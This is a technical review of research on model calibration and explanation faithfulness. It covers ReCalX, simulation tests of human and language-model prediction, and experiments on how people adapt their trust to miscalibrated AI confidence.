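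$$v(S) = E[\text{loss with nothing visible}] - E[\text{loss with } S \text{ visible}]$$

They then split this quantity into three parts:

$$v(S) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Y \,\|\, f_\emptyset)}_{\text{baseline bias}} + \underbrace{I(f_S, Y)}_{\text{information}} - \underbrace{CE(f_S)}_{\text{calibration error}}$$

Here $f_S$ is the model's output when given only $S$, $f_\emptyset$ is its output when given no input, and $Y$ is the correct label. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The baseline bias is the gap between the true class frequencies $P_Y$ and $f_\emptyset$. The information term is how much knowing the model's output reduces uncertainty about the label. The last term measures miscalibration with the same divergence, so its values aren't comparable with ECE values.

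The proof starts from the fact that a classifier's average cross-entropy is the uncertainty about the label that remains once its output is known, plus its calibration error. If $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty before seeing any output, the loss with $S$ visible is $H(Y) - I(f_S, Y) + CE(f_S)$. With nothing visible, the model gives the same output every time, and the loss is $H(Y)$ plus the baseline bias. Subtracting the loss with $S$ visible from the loss with nothing visible gives the formula, which has the same structure as the earlier one for squared error.

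The baseline bias is the same for every set of features, so it can't change their ranking, but the calibration error can. Take a task with two equally common classes and a model that predicts each with probability 0.5 when it sees nothing. Two features, each shown alone, give these results:

| | Share correct | Confidence | Information | Calibration error | Predictive power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
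| Feature 1 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.278 bits | 0.618 bits | −0.340 bits |
| Feature 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.119 bits | 0 | 0.119 bits |

Feature 1 is more than twice as informative but appears harmful because the model is so overconfident when given only that feature. With calibrated outputs, Feature 1 would have a predictive power of 0.278 bits and rank first.

The formula depends on the model giving one fixed output when nothing is visible. This is true when zeros or average values replace every feature, but not with blurring, which Decker and colleagues also use in their experiments, because a blurred photograph still contains some information.

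### A temperature for each level of masking

ReCalX, the method that Decker and colleagues propose, fits a separate temperature for each level of masking:

1. Divide the share of missing features into ten equal ranges, from 0–10% to 90–100%.
2. Take 200 labelled examples and make ten randomly masked copies of each for every range, which gives 2,000 inputs per range.
3. For each range, choose the temperature that minimises the cross-entropy on those inputs.
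4. When an explanation method queries the model, divide the logits by the temperature for that input's level of masking.

The researchers tested it on at least 5,000 new examples per data set. The image classifiers were two convolutional networks (ResNet50 and DenseNet121), a vision transformer (ViT) and SigLIP, which matches images to text. The tabular models were a plain neural network and a version of ResNet. These are some of the largest calibration errors at any level of masking, with black pixels or average values replacing the missing features:

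| Model | Uncalibrated | Ordinary temperature scaling | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |
| Plain network, electricity data | 0.153 | 0.166 | 0.016 |
| Tabular ResNet, credit data | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.077 |

Ordinary temperature scaling increased the largest error in 9 of the 16 comparisons in the main results, including 7 of the 8 on tabular data. This can happen if a model is slightly underconfident on complete inputs. The fitted temperature then makes all its predictions more confident, including those on masked inputs where it is already overconfident. ReCalX reduced the largest error in all 16 comparisons, although by only 7% for the tabular ResNet on the credit data.

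A single temperature would not have been enough even if Decker and colleagues had fitted it to masked inputs, because the calibration error varies with the amount of masking. The error usually grows as more features are masked, but ResNet50's was largest when few pixels were masked.

ReCalX also made explanations steadier. For 200 ImageNet photographs, the researchers made tiny changes to each image and measured how much the LIME, KernelSHAP and leave-one-out explanations changed. The average change fell in all 24 comparisons, by between 3% and 23%. The largest change fell too, though in one case only from 0.777 to 0.776. Steadiness is desirable, but a steady explanation can still be wrong. Fake-CAM's map, for example, would be perfectly steady because it is constant.

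### What the bound on individual explanations allows

Decker and colleagues also give a theorem about explanations of single predictions. Let $\phi$ be the explanation of the original model and $\phi^*$ the one it would have if it were perfectly calibrated at every level of masking, each with $d$ scores. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\frac{1}{d}\lVert \phi - \phi^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; 2\,CE_{\max} + \sqrt{8\ln(1/\delta)}$$

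where $CE_{\max}$ is the largest calibration error over all sets of visible features. They take this to mean that poor calibration can, at worst, distort individual explanations.

The bound is too loose to be informative. For 95% certainty, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the second term is about 4.9. Shapley values computed from probabilities lie between −1 and 1, so two of them can differ by at most 2, and the average squared difference can't exceed 4. The theorem therefore allows every possible explanation, even for a model with no calibration error.

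Accepting less certainty doesn't make the bound useful. If every score were wrong by 0.2, the average squared difference would be 0.04. The second term would fall to 0.04 only if the guarantee held with a probability of 0.02%. More data wouldn't help, because the term depends only on $\delta$. Even a tighter upper limit would show only how much damage miscalibration could do, not that it does any. The case for ReCalX therefore depends on the first theorem and the experiments.

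### Removing features and retraining

The main test of faithfulness was remove-and-retrain. Decker and colleagues ranked the features of each tabular data set by their Shapley values, averaged over 1,000 examples. They removed the top-ranked features, trained a new model on the rest and measured how much the loss increased. The new model is never tested on inputs that lack features it was trained on, so overconfidence on masked inputs can't distort the score directly.

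On the electricity data, removing the top three features increased the loss by 33% with ReCalX's ranking and by 24% with the original one. Wherever the two rankings differed, ReCalX's led to the larger loss. The researchers averaged each result over three training runs and found the same pattern on six more data sets and with LIME.

This is good evidence that ReCalX finds features that matter for predicting the label, but weaker evidence about which features the original model uses. Suppose a data set records people's height in both centimetres and inches, and the model uses only the centimetres. An explanation that ranks centimetres first is correct, but removing that column does not hurt the retrained model's performance, because it can use inches instead. If instead the model ignores a column with unique information, an explanation that wrongly ranks that column first will score well.

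ReCalX might benefit from this, because it uses the true labels to choose its temperatures. The test also doesn't quite match the theorem, which is about reductions in loss. Those reductions depend on the correct label, but the researchers ranked features by their average effect on the predicted probability.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* reports that Tropeano and colleagues found that calibration and the faithfulness of explanations changed independently when parts of language models were removed. This is evidence against a tight link, because the two should tend to rise and fall together if faithful explanations require good calibration. But removing parts of a model changes how it works, so the finding doesn't settle whether recalibrating an otherwise unchanged model improves its explanations.

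### Is it still the same model?

Scafarto and colleagues found that Dirichlet calibration affected the maps more than temperature scaling did. They suggest this is because Dirichlet calibration can change the predicted class. When the class changes, the new map explains a different prediction.

ReCalX avoids this because it changes only the temperature. Decker and colleagues also prove that, for any set of visible features, the recalibrated output contains the same amount of information about the label as the original. But an attribution compares the model's outputs across different sets of visible features, and ReCalX may use a different temperature for each set.

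For example, suppose a two-class model receives two yes-or-no features, $a$ and $b$, and ignores $b$. When $a$ is visible, the model's log-odds are 2 or −2, and it is well calibrated. When $a$ is missing, its log-odds are always 1.6, which gives the positive class a probability of 0.832 even though the two classes are equally common.

ReCalX would leave complete inputs alone. With one feature missing, the best temperature is about 2, a compromise between cases where $a$ is visible and cases where it isn't. With both missing, the best temperature is so high that the probability becomes 0.5. For an input where $a$ is "yes", the probabilities of the positive class are:

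| Visible features | Original model | With ReCalX |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.832 | 0.500 |
| $b$ only | 0.832 | 0.690 |
| $a$ only | 0.881 | 0.731 |
| Both | 0.881 | 0.881 |

A feature's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it, here over the two possible orders. In the original model, $a$ gets 0.049 and $b$ gets 0. With ReCalX, $a$ gets 0.211 and $b$ gets 0.170. The higher value for $a$ is arguably an improvement, because the original model's unjustified 0.832 hid most of $a$'s effect. But $b$ now gets 45% of the total importance, although it doesn't affect the model's logits. Adding $b$ raises the probability only because an input with fewer missing features gets a lower temperature.

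In a model with hundreds of features, each would probably get a similar small bonus, so the ranking might stay the same. Each feature's share of the importance would still change, and this would change the attribution entropy. A nearly constant bonus could also be part of why steadiness improved. A single temperature doesn't have this problem, since adding $b$ would still make no difference.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, fit their correction, MCal, to the model's own answers instead of the true labels. In one of their examples, a classifier correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but answers "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant areas and leave the tumour visible. MCal multiplies the logits by a matrix and adds an offset, both chosen so that a masked input tends to get the answer the model gave for the complete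 one. It can therefore change the model's answers on masked inputs, as intended.

Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal improved the sufficiency of LIME and SHAP explanations on brain scans. But MCal trains the model to keep its original answer on masked inputs, which is what a sufficiency test measures. The score could therefore improve even if the explanations didn't identify better features.

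One defence of both methods is that nobody plans to use the model on half-blackened images. The model's behaviour on them matters only because explanation methods rely on it, so correcting it is more like adjusting a measuring instrument than changing the model. This defence is reasonable for someone who wants to know which features contain useful evidence.

It is less persuasive for someone who needs to predict what a deployed system will do. If a bank's software automatically rejects any application with a fraud probability above 0.95, the uncalibrated probability determines which applications are rejected, so the model's overconfidence is part of the behaviour to explain. The bank could deploy the calibrated model instead, so that its decisions and explanations use the same probabilities for complete applications. This might change which applications it rejects, though.

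### Whether people took part

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations*, an earlier paper on ReCalX, compared explanations with existing records of which parts of an image people consider important. They also measured how much of the positive importance fell inside a human-drawn box around the object. Each test used 200 ImageNet photographs:

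| Model and method | Correlation with human attention, before → after | Share inside the box, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, Shapley values | 0.164 → 0.240 | 36.2% → 38.2% |
| ViT, Shapley values | 0.126 → 0.172 | 33.5% → 34.9% |
| SigLIP, Shapley values | 0.196 → 0.221 | 45.5% → 47.9% |
| DenseNet, LIME | 0.193 → 0.210 | 33.3% → 34.2% |
| ViT, LIME | 0.157 → 0.168 | 31.3% → 31.6% |
| SigLIP, LIME | 0.204 → 0.211 | 41.3% → 41.7% |

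Every figure improved, but the correlations stayed low and most of the gains inside the box were small. Both measures are closer to assessing plausibility than faithfulness. In Carter and colleagues' traffic-light case, for instance, a map that moved towards the object would become more plausible but less faithful.

Scafarto and colleagues call their smoother maps "human-friendly", but total variation involves no human judgment. A solid patch in the wrong place would also have low total variation. In all of these calibration experiments, people contributed only labels, boxes and records of attention, and nobody used an explanation to try to predict what the model would do.

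## Is a confident model easier for a person to predict?

In simulation tests, people predict a model's answers. This measures understandability more directly than a score computed from the model's own probabilities, but a model's accuracy and its confidence can each raise people's scores without improving their understanding of the model.

### How a simulation test works

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students had to predict the answers of two small neural networks. One labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The forward test had four steps:

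1. Study 16 examples, each with its correct label and the network's answer.
2. Predict the network's answers to 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. Study the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. Predict the answers to the same new inputs again.

The change in accuracy between steps 2 and 4 estimates how much the explanations helped. In the counterfactual test, students predicted the network's answers to altered inputs, first without explanations of the original answers and then with them.

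Students never saw an explanation of the answer they had to predict, because many explanations give the answer away. LIME's explanations, for example, included the predicted probability. Students also had to make a prediction for every input. If they could have skipped some, a method that produces narrow rules would have looked good because students would have answered only where the rules applied.

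In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) criticise this design because everyone first made the predictions without explanations, so practice could account for some of the improvement. They assigned different people to each condition instead.

### Knowing the answers without knowing the model

Suppose a model reads X-rays with 95% accuracy. A radiologist who always makes the correct diagnosis, but has never seen the model's output, can predict its answers 95% of the time by assuming that the model is right. Someone who understood the model completely would predict its answers 100% of the time. Understanding the model would therefore improve the radiologist's predictions by at most five percentage points, all from X-rays the model misreads.

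Scoring predictions separately for the model's correct answers and its errors makes the difference clear. The radiologist predicts all of the correct answers and none of the errors. Someone who could also predict half of the errors would score 97.5% overall, only slightly above the radiologist's 95%, but 50% on the errors.

Hase and Bansal's networks were 81% and 83% accurate, so a student who always gave the correct label would have predicted a network's answers about that often on ordinary inputs. In the balanced test, where half of the network's answers were wrong, the same student would have scored 50%.

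Accuracy can also create a misleading link between confidence and understanding. If the X-ray model were right on 99% of the images where it is confident and 75% of the others, the radiologist would correctly predict 99% of its confident answers and 75% of its unsure ones. Confident answers would seem easier to predict, even though the radiologist knows nothing about how the model works.

### Predicting a model that samples its answers

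Language models often draw their answers at random, according to the probability they assign to each one. If a model picks A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, a person who understands it perfectly should always predict A, and will be right 60% of the time. If the model picks A with probability 0.99, the same strategy is right 99% of the time.

In general, nobody can correctly predict a sampled answer more often than the model gives its most likely one. The highest possible simulation accuracy is therefore the model's average confidence, measured at the temperature used for sampling. Lowering the temperature raises this limit without making the model easier to understand. Temperature has no such effect if the model always gives its most likely answer, since it doesn't change which answer that is.

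For sampled answers, a better test asks people for probabilities and scores them with the logarithm of the probability they gave to the answer that came up. Let $p$ be the model's probabilities and $q$ the person's forecast. Adding and subtracting $\log p_k$ splits the expected score into two parts:

$$\sum_k p_k \log q_k = \sum_k p_k \log p_k - \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k} = -H(p) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

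$H(p)$ is the model's predictive entropy, which the person's forecast can't change. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero only if the forecast matches the model's probabilities, so this term reflects what the person understands.

Take the two message classifiers from the beginning. Model A looks for the word "refund" and has a confidence of 0.6, while Model B uses an opaque hash and has a confidence of 0.999. If both now sample their answers, different people would get these expected scores, in bits:

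| Person | Forecast for the likelier answer | Expected log score | Entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows A's rule and its confidence | 0.6 | −0.971 | 0.971 | 0 |
| Knows A's rule, but expects 90% confidence | 0.9 | −1.420 | 0.971 | 0.449 |
| Knows nothing about A | 0.5 | −1.000 | 0.971 | 0.029 |
| Knows nothing about B | 0.5 | −1.000 | 0.011 | 0.989 |

The first two people would have the same accuracy, because both predict the right answer 60% of the time. The divergence shows that one of them is wrong about how sure the model is.

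The divergence is also biased, but towards unconfident models. Someone who knows nothing about A loses only 0.029 bits, because there is little to know about a nearly random model. A test therefore still needs a baseline without explanations. The entropy is the same with and without an explanation, so it cancels when researchers subtract one log score from the other. They can then divide this difference, the gain from the explanation, by the initial divergence. Someone who learned A's rule and confidence would gain 0.029 bits and someone who learned B's would gain 0.989, but each would have gained 100% of what there was to learn.

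Subtracting a baseline from accuracy doesn't remove the effect of confidence. Suppose a person is guessing between two answers, and an explanation shows them which one the model is more likely to give. Their accuracy rises by 10 percentage points if the model gives that answer with probability 0.6, and by 49 points if the probability is 0.99.

### Taking the user's knowledge into account

Mukhopadhyay's measure used one model's uncertainty about another. Zhang, Karakasidis and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization*, replace the observing model with a human user. They define the explainability of a model's prediction $h$ as

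$$E(h \mid u) = C - H(h \mid u)$$

where $C$ is a constant and $u$ is a "user signal", something the user knows or notices about the input. For a classifier that flags offensive tweets, $u$ could be whether the tweet contains a word that the user associates with hate speech. $H(h \mid u)$ is the uncertainty about the prediction that remains once $u$ is known.

Suppose half of all tweets contain such a word, and the classifier flags 90% of those and 20% of the rest. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits for tweets with the word and 0.72 bits for tweets without it, an average of 0.60. The average would be zero if the classifier flagged exactly the tweets that contain the word.

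Making the classifier more confident would not change this score as long as it flagged the same tweets. Confidence matters only if the model samples its answers. In that case, $H(h \mid u)$ can't fall below the model's average predictive entropy, even if the user knows the input and understands the model completely, because the answers themselves are random.

A constant model, such as a classifier that never flags anything, gets a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this case, but their own linear example leads to it. The model there predicts $w_1 x + w_0$ from one feature $x$. If the entropy must not exceed $\eta$, the slope has to satisfy

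$$w_1^2 \le \frac{e^{2\eta}}{\sigma^2_{x \mid u}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{x \mid u}$ is the variance in $x$ that remains once $u$ is known. If that variance is 1, a limit of $\eta = 0$ allows a slope of up to 1, and $\eta = -3$ allows only 0.05. As the limit tightens further, the slope approaches zero and the model predicts the average every time.

The perfect score is correct as a measure of predictability, since anyone can predict a constant model. But it means a model can improve its score by ignoring its input. Zhang and colleagues limit this by training the model for accuracy and explainability together. When they predicted a day's highest temperature in Finland from its lowest, a tighter entropy limit gave larger errors.

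A better way to judge explanations would be to compare $H(h \mid u)$ for the same model with and without the explanation. A constant model would then score zero, because $H(h \mid u)$ would be zero in both cases.

The formula also assumes that users make the best possible use of what they know, and the experiments didn't test this with people. In the tweet experiment, $u$ recorded only whether a tweet contained one of the five most common words in offensive tweets. The researchers limited the entropy to 2 bits and reached 92.9% accuracy. But the entropy of a classifier with two possible answers can never exceed 1 bit, so that limit had no effect, and any simplification came from the limit on the decision tree's depth.

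### What people managed to predict

Explanations helped Hase and Bansal's students much less than one might expect, with only two statistically significant improvements. LIME raised accuracy on the census records by 11.3 percentage points across both kinds of test, from a baseline of about 71%. Explanations that compared the input with a similar known example raised accuracy on the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points. The researchers made 20 comparisons at the 5% level, so they could expect one significant result by chance. The estimates were also uncertain, usually by around 10 points either way, so the study could easily have missed moderate effects.

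The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the network gave its answer. These ratings did not predict whether they would get the counterfactual question right. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

A much larger study shows that people's ability to predict a model can change while the model stays the same. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 participants worked with a linear model that estimated New York apartment prices. Participants saw a model with either two or eight features. Half of each group could see the coefficients, and the others saw only the estimates. The two models gave the same rounded estimates for the apartments used to test how well participants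 could predict the model.

In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would estimate before seeing its answer. Simulation error, the difference between the guess and the estimate, was lowest for people who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model. People who saw all eight coefficients did worst, even compared with those who saw none, perhaps because they had too much information to take in.

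The models produced prices without probabilities, so differences in confidence can't explain these results. Seeing the coefficients also made people less likely to correct a large mistake by the model.

Colin and colleagues tested whether heat maps help people predict the outputs of image classifiers. Their experiments had 1,150 participants and three tasks. In one, a classifier distinguished huskies from wolves mainly by the background. Another used leaves from two plant families, which non-experts find hard to tell apart. The third used two species of fox that a standard classifier often confuses. In the husky and fox tasks, half of the examples were ones the classifier got wrong.

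Participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers to seven new ones, and they did this three times. Some saw heat maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests. A control group saw maps of visually striking regions, which had nothing to do with the classifier. The table gives each group's accuracy, combined over the three rounds, as a multiple of the accuracy without maps:

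| Heat map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (covers one patch at a time) | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Saliency (plain gradient) | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

With Grad-CAM, people predicted 84% of the husky classifier's answers in the last round, compared with 63% without heat maps. In the fox task, no method helped. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows which part of the image affects the classifier's answer, but not which feature of that part matters. Knowing the location is enough if the answer depends on snow, but much less useful if both classes depend on the shape of the ears.

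They also compared usefulness with faithfulness, measured by the area under the deletion curve. More faithful maps were not more useful and, if anything, were slightly less so. In the husky and leaf tasks, some of the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. Each task used a single classifier, so differences in confidence between models can't explain the mismatch within a task. The comparison covers only six methods per task, but it gives little reason to treat a good deletion score as evidence that an explanation will help people.

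*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) reports more encouraging results for a new bird classifier that scores each part of the bird using only the pixels in that part. In a pilot with 33 people, participants correctly predicted its decisions 51.5% of the time, compared with 46.5% and 33.3% with two other part-based classifiers and 38.4% with Grad-CAM.

Tomczyk and colleagues suggest that faithful explanations make a model's decisions easier to predict. But the part-based explanations came from different classifiers, so differences in accuracy or confidence could also have affected the scores. The results also include no group without explanations. The percentages are consistent with 99 trials per method, which would make the lead over the next best classifier only five trials.

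### Language models as predictors

Researchers increasingly use language models in place of human participants because they are much cheaper. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran 24,560 versions of a simulation test with GPT-4o-mini for about $7. They tested explanations that describe a classifier's decision in terms of concepts instead of single words. As in Colin and colleagues' experiments, the predictor, here GPT-4o-mini, studied examples with explanations and then predicted the classifier's answers on new examples without them.

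Poché and colleagues compared explanation methods only on the same classifier and data, since scores from different settings aren't comparable. This also prevents a method from winning because its classifier happens to be more confident. Non-negative matrix factorisation ranked best overall. Researchers later found that language models can do well on such tests by solving the task themselves, so it is less certain that the scores reflect the explanations.

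The same problem affects tests of language models' explanations of their own answers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tests whether these explanations lead people to expect the answers the model actually gives to related questions. In one example, GPT-4 says that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because most people there don't eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it says the opposite.

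Chen and colleagues defined precision as the share of related questions on which the model's answer matched the answer people inferred from its explanation. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, precision was about 80% on questions with two possible answers. Precision was unrelated to how plausible people found the explanations.

The 80% is hard to interpret because the study had no baseline without explanations. People could use their own knowledge to fill gaps in an explanation, and someone who knew the correct answers would often match an accurate model. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. Bad explanations therefore lower the score, but this test doesn't measure how much good ones add to what people already know.

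*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by using questions with no objectively correct answer, such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions. It also scored predictions by the divergence between the forecast and the model's probability of answering "yes", which removes the model's own entropy from the score. GPT-4 made each forecast after seeing ten similar questions and the model's probabilities for them, with or without explanations.

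On average, none of the explanation methods tested beat the examples alone. For the hiring decisions of Vicuna-7B, a small model of the time, always forecasting the average probability gave a divergence of 0.25. GPT-4 reduced this to 0.10 with examples alone and to between 0.09 and 0.13 with explanations. GPT-4 did forecast better when the researchers gave it explanations they knew to be true, so it could use a good explanation. Its results broadly agreed with those of human predictors, but not in every case.

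More recent models' explanations do better. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. A pair might be two heart patients whose records differ in one or two features. Five other language models saw the first case and the tested model's answer, then predicted its answer to the second case, with and without its explanation. The researchers divided the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

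$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

Explanations helped predictors for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11.0% to 36.5% after normalisation. But they could also mislead. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, with the explanation that it would not actively intervene. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

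The normalisation assumes that perfect prediction is possible, which is not true of sampled answers. Mayne and colleagues therefore asked two models the same questions repeatedly and calculated the gain for a predictor that always knew the most common answer:

| | Measured gain | Highest possible gain | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 35.6% | 77.8% | 46% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 34.9% | 91.0% | 38% |

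Qwen's explanations provided a larger share of the possible gain than the other model's did. Without adjusting for randomness, the two models' explanations look equally useful, because Qwen's answers were less consistent and this limited its score.

A gain in prediction may come from information about the task as well as about the model. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family (Claude instead of GPT, for example) that had given the same answer. The original explanations were better by only 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain, and the replacements achieved 88% to 95% as much.

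Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar pattern for questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini predicted how three small open-weight models would answer a second question about the same passage. The table shows the change in exactly correct predictions when it also saw an explanation of the first answer, in percentage points:

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
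|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most influential word in the passage | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Llama's reasoning also helped GPT-5-mini predict the other two models, by 18.2 points on average. About three quarters of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the passage or task that applies to any of the models. Rewriting the influential passages in more fluent language left gains of only about 2 points, so more fluent explanations did not make the models easier to predict.

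### Does confidence on one input make that answer easier to predict?

None of these experiments with people reports whether participants predicted a model better on inputs where it was more confident. The closest evidence comes from initial experiments by Mayne and colleagues that used language models as predictors. Explanations tended to improve predictions more on inputs where the explained model's stated confidence was higher.

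This correlation may arise because models explain themselves more faithfully when they are sure, but it could also appear if every explanation were equally informative. Each model answered each question once, and answers vary less when a model is confident, so learning which answer it favours improves prediction accuracy more. In the earlier calculation, the same information raised accuracy by 49 points at a confidence of 0.99 and by 10 points at 0.6. Stated confidence can also differ from the probabilities that the model samples from, which makes it hard to estimate how much of the correlation comes from randomness.

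## Do people judge a model better when its stated confidence is calibrated?

Outside simulation tests, people usually see a model's answer, often with a confidence figure, and have to decide whether to accept the answer. They can take a calibrated figure at face value, but a miscalibrated one may lead them to accept too many wrong answers or reject too many right ones, unless they learn to correct for the bias.

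### Learning to correct a biased figure

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn this. Their 200 participants each completed 50 trials, and every trial had the same steps:

1. Watch coloured dots move for one second.
2. See which colour an AI picked as the most common, with its confidence rounded to the nearest 10%.
3. Judge whether the AI was correct or wrong.
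4. Find out immediately whether that judgment was right.

The AI was simulated and was right half the time. Unknown to the participants, there were equal numbers of dots in each colour, so looking at the dots couldn't help them. They could beat chance only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

Each participant worked with one of four versions of the AI:

| Version | Median confidence when right | Median confidence when wrong | Human accuracy, trials 1–10 | Human accuracy, trials 41–50 |
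|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to handle overconfidence as well as they handled the standard version. At first they accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers, but only 19% by the end. Reversed confidence was much harder. In that group, 44% of participants failed to learn (their accuracy over the last 20 trials was 60% or lower), compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

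Li and Steyvers kept discrimination equal across the four versions. Confidence for right and wrong answers was always two units apart in log-odds, so an ideal judge could reach 97% accuracy with any version, including the reversed one. This isolates the effect of shifting or reversing the scale. But because the separation was nearly perfect, the results don't show how people would cope with a model whose confidence barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

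The standard version was not strictly calibrated either. Its distributions imply that answers with a displayed confidence of 60% were right about 96% of the time. So the experiment can't show whether calibrated confidence would have been better, but it does show that people can adapt about equally well to several kinds of miscalibration, as long as higher confidence means a better chance of being right.

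### A log-odds model of trust

To explain how people adapted, Li and Steyvers modelled each participant's trust in the AI. If the AI reports confidence $c$, the participant believes that it is right with probability $v$, where

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The intercept $b$ is baseline trust, which raises or lowers belief at every level of confidence. The slope $w$ is sensitivity to the AI's confidence. Someone who takes the AI's stated confidence at face value has $b = 0$ and $w = 1$. Participants started with estimated averages of $b = 0.60$ and $w = 0.69$, so when the AI reported 50% confidence, they thought it had about a 65% chance of being right.

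After each trial, the participant compares $v$ with the outcome $g$, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts both parameters:

$$b \leftarrow b + \alpha_b\,(g - v), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha_w\,(g - v)\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ set the size of each adjustment, and they can differ after right and wrong answers. For the overconfident AI, the average rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for $b$ and 0.05 for $w$. A participant with the average starting values would give an answer stated with 90% confidence a 0.89 probability of being correct. If that answer turned out to be wrong, baseline trust $b$ would drop from 0.60 to 0.19 and sensitivity $w$ from 0.69 to 0.59. The participant would then give the next answer stated with 90% confidence a 0.82 probability of being correct.

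Over 50 trials with the overconfident AI, baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while sensitivity rose to almost 3. At first, people believed most answers with a confidence above roughly 25%. By the end, their threshold was about two thirds, not far below the best possible one of 75%.

With reversed confidence, the people who learned ended with an average sensitivity of −2.15, so they had learned to read the confidence scale in reverse. The others ended at 0.01. They had stopped following the AI's confidence but hadn't learned to do the opposite. The model matched participants' actual judgments on 75% of trials.

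All this learning depended on immediate feedback. Someone who oversees a real model may learn the correct answer weeks later, or never. Li and Steyvers acknowledge this limitation, and also that their participants could not form their own opinions about the answer.

### With little or no feedback

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested people who had much less chance to learn. Participants judged whether a photo showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. People working alone were right about 65% of the time. The AI was right on 70% of the photos in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

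There were two experiments with 126 people each. Everyone practised on 10 photos and then judged 30 more without feedback. In the first experiment, the practice photos had no feedback either. In the second, the researchers told participants beforehand whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave them the correct answers during practice. In the table, misuse means accepting wrong advice, and disuse means rejecting correct advice:

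| Help during practice | AI's average confidence | Noticed the miscalibration | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 60% | 29% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 |
| No | 70% | – | 28% | 73% | 11.9 |
| No | 80% | 26% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 |
| Yes | 60% | 76% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 |
| Yes | 70% | – | 29% | 73% | 12.5 |
| Yes | 80% | 74% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 |

Without help, most people thought the miscalibrated AI's confidence was about right. The overconfident version led them to accept more wrong answers, and the underconfident version led them to reject more correct ones. The AI improved people's accuracy most when its average confidence matched its accuracy.

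People who were told that the AI was overconfident accepted fewer of its wrong answers but rejected more of its correct ones, so their final accuracy hardly changed. They could have subtracted 10 points from each confidence figure, but instead they came to trust the AI's predictions less, even though it was right just as often in every group.

Ten practice photos may have been too few for people to learn a better correction. The AI's confidence also stayed within 15 points of its average, so it gave people much less information than in Li and Steyvers' experiment. Still, calibration clearly helped in this setting, which is more realistic for many uses of AI.

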